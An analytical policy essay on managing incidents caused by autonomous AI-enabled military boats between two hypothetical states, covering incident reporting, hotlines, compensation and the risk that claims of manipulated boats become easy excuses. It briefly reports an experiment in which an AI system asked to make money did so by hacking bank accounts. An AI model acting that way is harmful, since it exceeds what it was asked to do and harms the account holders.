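Militaries have strong reasons to automate in this way. In the war game's scenario, the fleet commander asked to use the AI system because crews could not keep up with the boats and aircraft around them. Horowitz warns that the speed of AI-enabled warfare pressures leaders and makes them more likely to rely on quick, intuitive judgments. But he also says that software that spots a threat sooner could give people more time to think.

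A hotline cannot stop an exchange that lasts a few seconds, but it can help prevent the next one if the machines pause first. The automatic tripwires that the American AI commission proposed would matter more here than a faster hotline.

### Which remedies would help?

A duty to report every serious incident, whatever the cause, would help A's watch officer most. The officer would not have to persuade anyone that manipulation was likely, and B could not treat the call as a confession or an accusation. But the duty would do little to get near misses reported, because B would not know that A had failed to report one. A voluntary scheme like Karson and Koh's would be easier to agree on. A and B could compromise by requiring notice of any shot at the other's ships or aircraft and leaving the reporting of near misses voluntary.

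States may not honor a duty to notify during a war. Horowitz expects an agreement on autonomous incidents to work best in peacetime. Even then, he thinks a state would find it hard to convince others that a software failure was an accident, partly because outsiders can't observe how autonomous a system is.

Standing the boats down is the best of the costly acts, for the reason in the table. Compensation is less convincing, because a rich state can easily afford to pay for a strike that it ordered. After bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the United States paid $28 million for the building and $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, yet many people in China still do not accept that the bombing was a mistake. A should pay because it caused the damage, but should not expect the money to prove that the attack was unintended. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026),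 a study of how mock jurors assign fault, notes that moral blame and financial responsibility differ, so B's public might accept that A meant no harm and still expect full payment.

A and B could host the link in an office that has both civilian and military leadership. Karson and Koh, who prefer a civilian host, mention the American nuclear centre as a precedent. Its director comes from the State Department, and the deputy is a senior officer on active duty. With that arrangement, a civilian office could keep the link open and still have someone who knows whom to call in the navy.

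The two sides also need to assign officials with matching roles. MacCarthy and Schonander write that US-China talks on AI in Geneva in 2024 stalled because one side sent political officials and the other sent technical ones. Asia Society warns that without agencies able to set thresholds and authorise follow-up, a leader's endorsement "produces a channel rather than a process". For A and B, the best arrangement is probably a civilian office on each side, with naval officers on every shift, that sends the same numbered message to the other side's foreign ministry and fleet headquarters.

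### Would an easy excuse make states careless?

If B holds its fire whenever A says that somebody tricked one of A's boats, A has less reason to make its boats hard to trick. It could put them to sea before they are ready and explain the accidents afterwards. A cynical government might keep a few vulnerable boats so that it always has an excuse.

Some evidence supports this worry. In an experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), people read about a user who asked an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. They blamed the system more than the user. If people react to weapons in the same way, the government that armed the boat may escape some of the blame. The war game also gives reason for concern. Some teams of experts were told that the AI system judged threats correctly 70–85% of the time and others that it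 did so 95–99% of the time, but this made no significant difference to the rules they recommended for using it.

Horowitz argues, however, that militaries want their systems to work and dislike losing control of weapons. A boat that outsiders can steer also endangers its owner, since the next false track could make one of A's own ferries look like an attacker. These are good reasons to doubt that many navies would leave boats vulnerable on purpose, but a navy in a hurry might still do so by accident.

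The excuse should also become less effective with repeated use, as Ukraine's did in Finland. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* uses a psychological model in which blame for unintended harm depends on whether someone had a duty to prevent it and was able to. After the first attack, A knows about the weakness and has had a chance to fix it.

B can reduce the problem by accepting the explanation only as a reason to hold fire that night. A would still pay full compensation and would keep every boat with the same agent disarmed until A had explained the repair. If the same trick worked again, B would treat the result as A's fault. But B would find it hard to tell whether it was the same trick, because the records that would show this belong to A.
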